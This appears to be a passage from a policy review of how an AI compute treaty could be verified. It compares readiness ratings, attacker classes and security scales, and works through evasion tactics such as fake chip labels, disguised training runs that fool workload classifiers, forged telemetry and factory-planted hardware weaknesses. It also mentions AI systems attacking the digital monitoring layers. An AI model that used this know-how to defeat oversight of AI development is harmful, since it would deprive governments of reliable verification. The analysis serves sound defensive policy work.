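They recommend similar checks for taps and sensors. All parties would use the same design, which would be as simple as possible and open for everyone to examine. The prover would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and oversee their manufacture to make sure they contained no spying equipment. The verifier would want a supply chain it trusted and enclosures that its inspectors could check for tampering. This view of security is broader than that of the flexHEG memo, which left out the assembly chain.

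### Pessimistic assumptions in place of a rating

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, try to reach conclusions that will remain true even if circumstances turn out badly. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small sites too.
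- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given number of chips can produce a much more capable model.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

They then ask which agreements states could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
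|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from no to yes for data centres is the most important result for a treaty on AI computing. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues think could achieve it, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Weapons are harder to verify because they move and states are especially unwilling to expose them.

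Pessimistic assumptions can reveal a weakness that a readiness rating does not show. Scher and Thiergart give limits on the connections between chips a high readiness grade and estimate that they could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a finished model and send text to users, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run, because chips that train together have to exchange far more data. Most of the equipment already exists, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

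But Scher and Thiergart also warn that better methods of distributed training may defeat these limits. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work well, so they could not safely rely on the limits alone. If that assumption is right, the mechanism with the high grade is easy to install but may soon stop working.

None of the four assumptions covers an important risk, that the prover could break the verification equipment. Harack and colleagues treat this as a design problem and discuss secure enclosures and ways for both sides to examine hardware and code. Their "yes" is therefore a judgement that engineers could build adequate equipment within five years, and it doesn't show that any equipment has already withstood an attack by a state.

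The assumption of "serious effort" is also optimistic, and Scher and Thiergart's estimates similarly depend on strong political will. A TRL has the advantage of recording what a technology has already done, whereas the five-year column is a forecast of both engineering and politics.

### Data centre inspections in all five surveys

Inspection of data centres appears in all five surveys, and at first they seem to disagree about it.

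| Survey | Data centre inspections | Monitoring in or beside the chip | Where the attacker comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Expertise exists, but standards are undecided | Needs hardware research | A separate list of evasion techniques |
| Scher and Thiergart | High, under a year for counting chips | Medium, 2–5 years for a flexHEG | The threat model, and notes beside the grades |
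| Barnett and colleagues | High | Low | Not in the definitions |
| Baker and colleagues | A support for several layers | Open to circumvention without much more research | The choice of the weakest claim, and the security analysis |
| Harack and colleagues | One component of a larger system | Part of a possible system within a few years | The design of the equipment |

The high ratings are reasonable if inspectors only have to count chips. They would not have to look at every chip. If a prover declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who look for 59 randomly chosen chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

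The prover would try to fill the gaps. Scher and Thiergart point out that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against an adversary, and they estimate that secure identities for chips would take one to three years. Until then, a prover could put cheap circuit boards in the racks and label them with the missing chips' serial numbers. Inspectors could respond by switching on and testing the chips in their sample, which would take longer and require more access. A prover with enough warning might also bring the missing chips back for the inspection. Scher and Thiergart therefore want permanent cameras and guarded exits if visits are too infrequent.

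Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run, and they consider the development of that hardware unfinished. This explains how Barnett and colleagues can rate inspections as ready while Harack and colleagues find that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computations. Inspectors can count chips now, but to verify a limit on training, they must also know how the owner used them.

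Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code, which would require no new hardware. This would expose some of the most sensitive information a government has. To limit the exposure, they suggest that an inspector read the code briefly while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards, the inspector would watch only the instruments and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. They estimate that this would take less than two years to develop. They are less sure that the patterns would stay stable, or that the inspector could tell whether the code shown was the code that was running.

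Baker and colleagues see inspections mainly as a way to check other equipment at random for tampering. If the inspections failed, several layers could therefore become weaker at once.

### Could one state defeat several layers?

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the others. Satellites may miss an underground data centre, for example, but its electricity use may reveal it. This works well as long as the methods have different weaknesses, but a state that controls the site, the staff and the electricity supply may be able to evade them all at once.

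A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that each of the six layers has an even chance of detecting a certain violation. If they fail independently, the prover escapes all six 1 time in 64, or about 1.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the prover, because it controls the building, can defeat the chip features, taps and sensors together or not at all, and that its security service can likewise silence both whistleblowers and interviewees or neither. Only three independent chances of detection remain, including foreign intelligence, and the prover escapes 1 time in 8. If all six layers shared a single weakness and so failed together or not at all, the prover would escape half the time.

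Such failures could coincide in several ways. The same cameras might guard the chips, the taps and the sensors, so a false video feed would expose all of them. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could prevent employees from contacting the verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews, but the state could pressure the people who attend. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the mechanisms would hold up against AI systems far more capable than humans, which might attack all the digital layers at once.

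The number of useful layers also depends on the size of the violation. If a rule covers small uses of computing, Baker and colleagues expect sensors to miss violations smaller than the sensors' margin of error. Staff are also less likely to reveal a project that involves only a few people. This leaves chip features and network taps as the most promising layers, and is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to large uses.

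Hidden data centres pose a different problem because they have no official taps or sensors. One solution is a chip that blocks unapproved work wherever the chip is used. But the verifier would first have to find all the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips without this feature, probably using intelligence and satellite images. Baker and colleagues accept that this would make such chips only partly independent of the other layers.

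They call the six layers "largely independent" and propose several ways to keep them so. At a shared computing cluster, the verifier would supply and operate the machines, while the prover would guard the building and control what information leaves it, so neither side would have the cluster to itself. One layer could use tamper protection inside the chips and another could use it around the servers, so that the same attack would be less likely to defeat both. Separate chips could also repeat safety tests on AI models with different test questions.

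Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every implementation problem they identified, including many kinds of cheating. They suggest pilot projects and red teams to improve the layers that rely on hardware. Their work makes a reasonable case for building several layers, but does not show how independent those layers would be in a rival's data centre. A red team could test that by breaking one layer and using what it gained to attack the next. If the first break cut the time needed for the second from a year to a week, the verifier should not count the two layers separately.

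The prover has less control over national intelligence than over any other layer, because the verifier's own agencies collect it. It can help find a hidden data centre, but not reliably. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carrier reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to power a secret site without using the public grid.

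Intelligence is much less useful for checking declared work. According to Harack and colleagues, states can observe broad patterns such as investment in chips and power supplies, but they cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations without cooperation. The verifier must therefore rely mostly on equipment and people within the prover's reach to learn what a declared data centre has computed, and independence between layers is hardest to guarantee there.

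## The 2026 feasibility taxonomy: readiness bands beside three classes of attacker

The surveys of 2024 and 2025 graded readiness in words such as "high" and "medium", and each survey defined them differently. In an April 2026 preprint, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester returned to the numbered TRL scale, using it to sort 20 mechanisms for checking or controlling the use of AI chips into four bands. Ansari separately described three classes of attacker. A treaty negotiator needs both kinds of information about the same equipment, but the preprint connects them for only a few of the mechanisms.

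### Four bands and what a treaty needs

The list contains seven ways of monitoring chips, six ways of verifying claims about them and seven means of enforcement. Some, such as export controls, need no new hardware.

| Band | Levels | Ansari's definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | TRL 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies' billing records |
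| Near-term | TRL 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, software-based location checks |
| Requires R&D | TRL 2–3 | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | TRL 1 | A concept without a clear path to implementation | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed cryptographically |

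Ansari rates the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. The rating may therefore describe a version that engineers built for a cooperative customer.

Ansari then considers how well the mechanisms suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate, and voluntary rules within the industry. The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. A domestic regulator needs only billing records and identity checks because it has legal power over the cloud companies. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari names six core mechanisms, four of which are in the "requires R&D" band: on-chip metering, flexHEGs, built-in off-switches, and proof of training, in which the prover records a training run in enough detail for a verifier to check it.

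The other two core mechanisms are exceptions. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable and controls on chipmaking equipment as partly deployable. Ansari also considers chip registries and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and rates them as at least near-term. Most of the mature mechanisms help a verifier find and count chips, while most of the immature ones would show or limit what the chips compute. The same division explained the surveys' apparent disagreement about inspections.

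Harack and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025, finding that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. This is compatible with Ansari's finding, partly because Harack and colleagues looked for agreements that would suit the available methods. Ansari's 20 categories also omit network taps, which Baker and colleagues consider one of the more promising layers, and include a trusted computing cluster only as an aid to proof of training. Ansari's finding therefore applies to the mechanisms on the list and does not show that every route to a treaty depends on immature technology.

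Ansari also warns that governments can demand new features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them. By one published estimate, developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun when the preprint appeared, this process would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, but shows no calculation for either date.

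### Ratings that change with the attacker

Nine of the 20 mechanisms have two ratings. The table gives six of them.

| Mechanism | Higher rating | Lower rating | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Deployable in cooperative settings | Near-term if it must resist evasion | Attacker |
| Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware | Requires R&D at governance grade | Attacker |
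| Chip location checks | Near-term in software | Requires R&D in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Attacker and design |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Near-term for recognising AI work | Difficulty of the task |
| Compute licensing | Deployable as a reporting duty | Requires R&D if the chip enforces it | Design |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically | Speculative politically | Politics |

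Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is running from readings such as power and memory use. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, citing *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators. The figure originally comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues used 3,430 labelled jobs from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to train software to recognise which type of AI model a job involved. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which introduced the labelled data, describes all the labelled jobs as AI training.

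The software therefore never had to distinguish AI training from anything else, and nobody was trying to disguise the work. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because Weiss and colleagues seem to have split the recordings into training and test data by chip. Two chips working on the same job could have ended up on opposite sides of that split.

Ansari does not repeat the warnings that *Governing Through the Cloud* attached to the figure. Researchers in this field had mostly produced the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, and had tested only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

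Later evidence supports Ansari's "deployable" rating better than the 95 per cent figure does. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs, including scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, such as temperature and power. Their software, trained on undisguised jobs, classified new undisguised jobs correctly 97.6 per cent of the time on average.

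Ansari had written that nobody had systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. When they first disguised the training jobs, the same software detected between 6 and 96 per cent of them, depending on the disguise. They then improved the disguises and the software in turn over five rounds, trying 20 families of disguise in all. The final software reached 98.2 per cent accuracy over the whole collection and averaged 92.2 per cent against families left out of its training.

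However, a prover would choose its best disguise rather than an average one. Against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, whose designers could study the software's inner workings, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The verifier did better when a job used several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent on machines with up to eight. This is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips, although nobody has shown that the result holds at that scale. The software also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work.

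All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. A state that runs its own data centre also controls the software that reports them, so it could send invented readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want the chip to protect the readings and sign them before they leave it, and they want the monitoring software to prove that nobody has replaced it. Their requirements come close to governance-grade attestation, which Ansari places in the "requires R&D" band. Under NASA's rule that the least mature element sets the level, workload classification against a state belongs in that band too. This is one band below the "near-term" rating Ansari gives for resisting evasion.

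Another solution is to measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training runs. An improved version of the software caught at least 99 per cent of the runs under three of the disguises, even when the disguise was absent from its training data, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent, but they designed it for that disguise, so the result is weaker evidence that the software would catch a new one.

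The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A determined state could accept that delay, which is far short of the hundredfold delay Scher and Thiergart hoped for. The operator cannot forge the probe's readings in software, but the treaty has to give the verifier physical access to the machines, probably continuous monitoring on site, and a way to protect the probe itself.

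Remote attestation has a similar split. Cloud companies already offer it on the H100, so the rule of rating the most advanced documented version could have put the commercial form in the top band. Ansari rates it near-term, apparently because engineers would still have to build a governance system on top of it. This is close to NASA's practice of lowering a proven system's level when its environment changes. Ansari uses "governance grade" to mean resistant to states that have physical access to the chip, and considers the gap between the commercial and governance grades substantial but narrowing.

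### Commercial, non-state and state attackers

Ansari's three classes differ in their tools and in how many chips they could attack.

- Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to work mainly through software, and thinks that existing protections such as signed firmware could in principle stop them.
- Well-resourced non-state groups, working in countries that tolerate them, could add physical attacks with equipment that is on general sale. They would attack selected chips and not whole data centres.
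- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, study it and alter its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and is more worried that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture.

The attacker classes help explain why a design may need more circuitry than it first appears to. The proposal for embedded off-switches allows about 40,000 transistors for each small security circuit. Ansari thinks this is tight once designers add defences against the non-state groups, judging by the experience of smartcard and payment terminal makers. An off-switch meant to stop only commercial actors might need fewer of these defences and so be closer to deployment. But the off-switches have a single rating, "requires R&D", whichever attacker they have to stop.

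### Whether tamper evidence is enough

Ansari concludes from these three classes that governance hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Against commercial and non-state attackers, it only has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Against states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is how Ansari describes the IAEA's approach. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard for flexHEGs, which they wanted to be robust even against tampering by states.

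Tamper evidence is the lower standard and would be much easier to meet. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident chips, including seals and video surveillance, as highly feasible and estimate that they would take one to five years. By contrast, they list tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties of a flexHEG. They also warn that tamper evidence helps to find violators but does not stop them, so the parties need some means of enforcement.

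*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a technical reason to think tamper evidence could work. An attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection. However, an attacker who learns a key by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions may leave no mark. Ansari considers such measurements feasible even for non-state groups.

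Inspectors also need access to the chips. If a state does not want inspectors in its data centres, Shavit suggests removing the storage from the chosen servers and taking the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its records and look for tampering. They need the records because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. Finding no tampering only gives the verifier a reason to trust the records.

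Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable, but gives no separate rating for inspections that have to catch a state cheating. Yet the preprint cites a framework for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and monitoring to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. Tamper evidence against a state depends on roughly this kind of inspection, so physical inspection should arguably have had a split rating too.

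At random moments, each chip in Shavit's design saves a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory, together with a cryptographic fingerprint. The prover keeps a record of every training run, and the verifier checks that the fingerprints on a sample of chips match these records. A prover who wants to hide a run has to tamper with its chips to stop them from saving accurate copies. The inspectors must therefore examine enough chips to find an altered one.

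In simplified form, the number of chips n that inspectors must sample to have a probability p of finding evidence is

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × r),

where q is the share of the prover's chips that took part in the violation and r is the chance that inspectors recognise the evidence on such a chip. The sample of 59 that could reveal 5,000 missing chips among 100,000 would also be enough for 5,000 altered ones, but only if inspectors recognised every alteration. If they recognise one in five, they need 299 for the same 95 per cent chance, and if they recognise one in a hundred, they need about 6,000. The seal tests at Los Alamos suggest that a verifier should measure r before relying on it.

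Shavit calculates the inspections needed for a hypothetical worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Raising the limit to 10^26 operations would cut the number of inspections to about a tenth. But if the prover had altered the chips and inspectors recognised only one in five, the 10^25 limit would require about 1,160 inspectors.

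A prover caught 30 days after the end of a run already has the model and, as Shavit notes, can copy it undetected. To catch the run earlier, inspectors would have to look for a smaller amount of computing. Finding it when it is a tenth complete, for example, would take about ten times as many inspections. A tamper-proof device, if it works, avoids this problem by stopping the run.

Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale also depends on how many chips the prover has to alter. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 H100s working at full speed could complete a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations in a year. Ansari gives no cost per chip, but if altering each one cost $10,000, a figure invented for illustration, the prover would pay about $40 million, or a third of what the chips cost to buy. A state could afford that. However, inspectors would have several thousand chances to find an altered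 chip, which supports Ansari's conclusion better than the expense does.

Tamper evidence is weakest against the threat that Ansari considers most serious for states. If someone has planted a weakness at the factory, the chip arrives with its packaging intact and looks like every other chip of its model. Inspectors would recognise none of the altered chips, so r would be zero and no sample would be large enough to detect one. Shavit raises the related possibility that the chipmaker and the prover could agree on firmware with a hidden way to switch off the records. Ansari suggests cutting chips open to examine their structure, but matching a finished chip to its design is an unsolved problem. A treaty would therefore also need supervision of design and manufacture, whether it relied on tamper evidence or on the tamper-proof standard.

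### How far to trust the ratings

Only four of the 20 mechanisms have ratings that mention an attacker: workload classification, location checks, remote attestation and the use of trusted execution environments to prove facts about a workload. The descriptions beside the other 16 ratings do often list weaknesses. Ansari does not assign any rating to one of the three classes by name, so a negotiator cannot look up whether power monitoring, for instance, would work against a non-state group but fail against a state.

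The top band is also defined more loosely than in the standard scale. It admits "functional prototypes" without requiring a test in an operational environment, so a prototype that runs only in a laboratory could qualify. An early prototype of the flexHEG exists, so a generous assessor could call the device deployable, and one who followed the standard scale could call it near-term. Ansari puts it in the "requires R&D" band, which is defined as having no working prototype. This rating is sensible for a device meant to resist states, but it rests more on Ansari's judgement than on the definitions.

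Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's assessment of published literature, without a formal survey of experts or an independent readiness review, and that secret work may be more advanced. Several ratings also rely on earlier surveys. Those for on-chip metering and physical inspection, for example, draw on Barnett and colleagues, so agreement between the two papers adds little evidence. The 95 per cent figure, an experimental result, changed meaning as it passed from one review to the next.

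The preprint appears to have only one version and no published reply. The two more recent experiments on disguised training would give Ansari reason to revise at least the entry on workload classification. They provide the missing tests against evasion and show that the rating now depends mainly on whether the prover can forge the readings.

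## Scales that rate the attacker, or add security to readiness

Ansari described three classes of attacker but linked few of the readiness ratings to them. Specialists in computer security, auditing and military technology have tried other ways to combine the two. Some of their scales start with the attacker and specify what a system must withstand. Others start with readiness and add a second measurement, such as trust or data quality. None of these scales was designed for a treaty between rival states, so a negotiator could borrow parts of them but could not adopt any whole.

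### Attackers who have to hide, and attackers who do not

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), considers AI chips with built-in features that enforce rules such as export controls. It argues that the defences these features need depend on the setting in which people use the chips, and distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It also discusses introducing the features in stages.

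The settings differ in how willing the chip's owner is to cheat and risk being caught. In the first, the owner has little reason to cheat. A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to get away with it, and an open adversary does not mind being caught. Aarne later used the same distinction in work on flexHEGs, where it determines whether an enclosure only has to show evidence of tampering or also has to disable the chip.

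A treaty could use this scale to state which kind of adversary its equipment must withstand. The parties would have to choose before they built anything, because the setting can change overnight without any change to the hardware.

The three settings describe what an adversary is willing to do, but not what it is able to do. Two governments could both be covert adversaries even if only one had a laboratory that can alter circuits inside a chip. CNAS warns that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these technologies to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and Kulp and colleagues found the same for Nvidia's chips. But the settings don't specify the attacker's budget, staff or equipment, which a tester could use to plan an attack.

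### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024), describes the attacker in much more detail. It is about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for that training. The report sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), each with a matching security level (SL1 to SL5).

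| Pair | Operations in this class | What a system at this level should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Can likely thwart them |
| OC2 and SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort | Can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 and SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Can likely thwart them |
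| OC4 and SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can each mount more than 100 a year | Can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5 and SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The claim in the last row is weaker than the others. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and expected that doing so would require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later outlined a national effort to reach it.

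To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and staging an armed break-in. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, and adjusted the results after further discussion. Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals could leave itself open to all eight.

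The levels also require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number increases because RAND assumes that the strongest attackers have techniques defenders have never seen.

RAND's minor revision of June 2024 corrected formatting, added acknowledgements and expanded an appendix on attack methods. *Threat Model*, a page from a later standard for SL5, compares the strongest class of attacker to 1,000 people who spend years on one operation, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

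These figures make it easier to judge a red-team test. Suppose ten specialists attack a treaty monitor for two months, or 20 person-months of work, and fail. If 1,000 people spent three years on the same monitor, they would do 36,000 person-months of work, 1,800 times as much. The failed attack might justify a claim about OC3, but a negotiator who has to worry about OC5 learns little from it.

RAND's scale would give treaty negotiators a common vocabulary for such claims, since "resistant to OC4" is more informative than "secure". The list of methods would also help a red team avoid testing only the attacks it knows best. The scale is weaker at its highest levels, which matter most for a treaty. Some of RAND's experts thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two assessors could therefore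 agree on the definition of SL5 but disagree about whether a particular site had reached it.

A more basic difficulty with using the levels in a treaty is that they are based on the assumption that the organisation running the data centre wants to protect it. Under a treaty, that organisation is the prover, which would employ the guards, vet the staff and keep the access logs. RAND acknowledges that security will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have conducted operations on their own soil. A treaty monitor would always face this difficulty, and the company might also be helping the intelligence service.

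An SL5 data centre might be harder to verify than an ordinary one. Its owner would isolate the network, forbid outside devices near the weights and disable most communication at the hardware level. These measures would also keep out the verifier's instruments.

Protecting a measurement also differs from protecting a large file. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so one of RAND's measures for SL4 is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. This limit would slow a thief, but a prover might need to change only one bit to turn a failed check into a pass.

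The levels are better suited to cases where both governments want to keep others out. For example, the governments could require SL4 or SL5 for a jointly guarded computing cluster that analyses the evidence. The prover could also ask for a certain level before letting the verifier's equipment handle data about the prover's models.

### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score the difficulty of each attack on five factors. The table gives the points in the general evaluation methodology for version 3.1 of the standard.

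| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
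| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The total shows how capable an attacker must be to carry out the attack. An attack that scores up to 9 requires only a "basic" attacker, 10 to 13 an "enhanced-basic" one, 14 to 19 a "moderate" one, and 20 to 24 a "high" one. Attacks that score 25 or more are "beyond high". A product resists a given class of attacker if every workable attack the evaluators find requires a stronger attacker.

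The access score, which the methodology calls the window of opportunity, covers how long an attacker needs with the product and how many samples the attack takes. Access is rated difficult for an attack that uses up 100 samples, and unlimited if the attacker can easily get all the samples needed and use them without risk of detection.

A hypothetical attack on a treaty monitor takes an expert one month and uses up 100 monitors. It requires specialised equipment and design documents that the manufacturer shares only with partners.

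| Factor | Outsider | Prover with unlimited samples | The same prover, after the design is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 14 |
| Attacker needed | Beyond high | Moderate | Moderate |

If this is the easiest attack on the monitor, the monitor resists even "high" attackers as long as they are outsiders. If the attacker owns unlimited samples, the score for the same device falls by ten points, and it resists only "enhanced-basic" attackers. Publishing the design lowers the score by another three points. The prover could also use spare monitors to run several experiments at once. If this cut the time to two weeks, the total would be 12, and the monitor would resist only "basic" attackers.

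The prover in an AI treaty will usually have both access and knowledge, because it holds the equipment and helps to audit the design. Negotiators who borrowed this table could therefore set both factors to zero. The score would then depend on time, expertise and equipment, the obstacles that would remain in a rival's laboratory. This simple change would stop a manufacturer from quoting a score earned against outsiders.

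But the table was not designed for an attacker who can work for years. Any attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points, whether it takes seven months or seven years. If the attack also needs one expert, the total is 25, even if the attacker has unlimited samples, a public design and standard tools. Evaluators would class that attack as "beyond high", and the product could still earn the strongest claim of resistance. So one patient expert might be able to defeat a monitor with the highest rating.

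The score also treats every attacker as if it had to start from nothing. RAND points out that states develop attack methods in advance and reuse them many times, so one more operation takes far fewer resources than the total suggests. An attack that needs bespoke equipment gets seven points for it even if the prover's laboratory bought that equipment years ago. A single total also doesn't show how much work it takes to repeat the attack on another 5,000 devices. In the seal tests at Los Alamos, repeating the attack was the cheapest part.

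Attacks may also score lower on time and expertise as AI improves. If a model can do in a day what used to take an expert two months, the same attack scores seven points lower for time and perhaps lower for expertise too. The parties would therefore have to rescore old attacks as well as look for new ones.

### Audits that assume the company may be lying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) rates how much an auditor has to take on trust. It calls for independent experts to check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, with deep access to information the companies do not publish. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves. Ansari cites this framework in discussing inspections.

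AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues consider a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

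A treaty could use this idea alongside a readiness level. Suppose two teams of inspectors use the same well-tested power meter. One team chooses which cables to measure and finds out where the other cables lead, while the second team measures the cables the prover points out. The meter has the same TRL in both cases, but an assurance level would record that only the first team has any protection against being misled.

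Brundage and colleagues also propose a good way to deal with old ratings. Each audit finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a new review. For treaty equipment, one assumption could be that no known AI model can complete an agreed set of hacking tasks. If a model completed them, the rating would lapse even if the prover denied that the threat had grown. The governments would still have to agree beforehand on the tasks and on who runs the test.

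Other parts of the framework are harder to transfer to a treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a government could make audits a condition of selling to it, and they propose an official body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government can also punish a company that obstructs an audit. Two rival states have no such authority above them, so the treaty would have to create one that both accept.

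An assurance level also applies to a finding, not a piece of equipment, so a funder cannot use it to judge whether a tamper sensor needs two more years of development. Because a treaty between rivals would need something close to AAL-4, negotiators can currently use the scale mostly to see which assurances are out of reach. Brundage and colleagues do propose research to make the upper levels affordable, along with early pilots of AAL-3, followed by AAL-4.

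### Readiness and trust on separate axes

Operators have to give up some control over spacecraft that make their own decisions, a problem that ordinary hardware does not raise. In 2019, the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, set up a group to work on this. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) presents the scale that the group developed, which has two axes with nine levels each, one for readiness and one for trust.

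The readiness axis is similar to the standard scale, running from an early idea to successful missions. The trust axis depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. The designer has to be satisfied at levels 1 and 2, and a tester at levels 3 and 4. Operators judge the system in a simulation at level 5, in a relevant environment at level 6, and in an operational environment at level 7. Level 8 adds conditions known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system.

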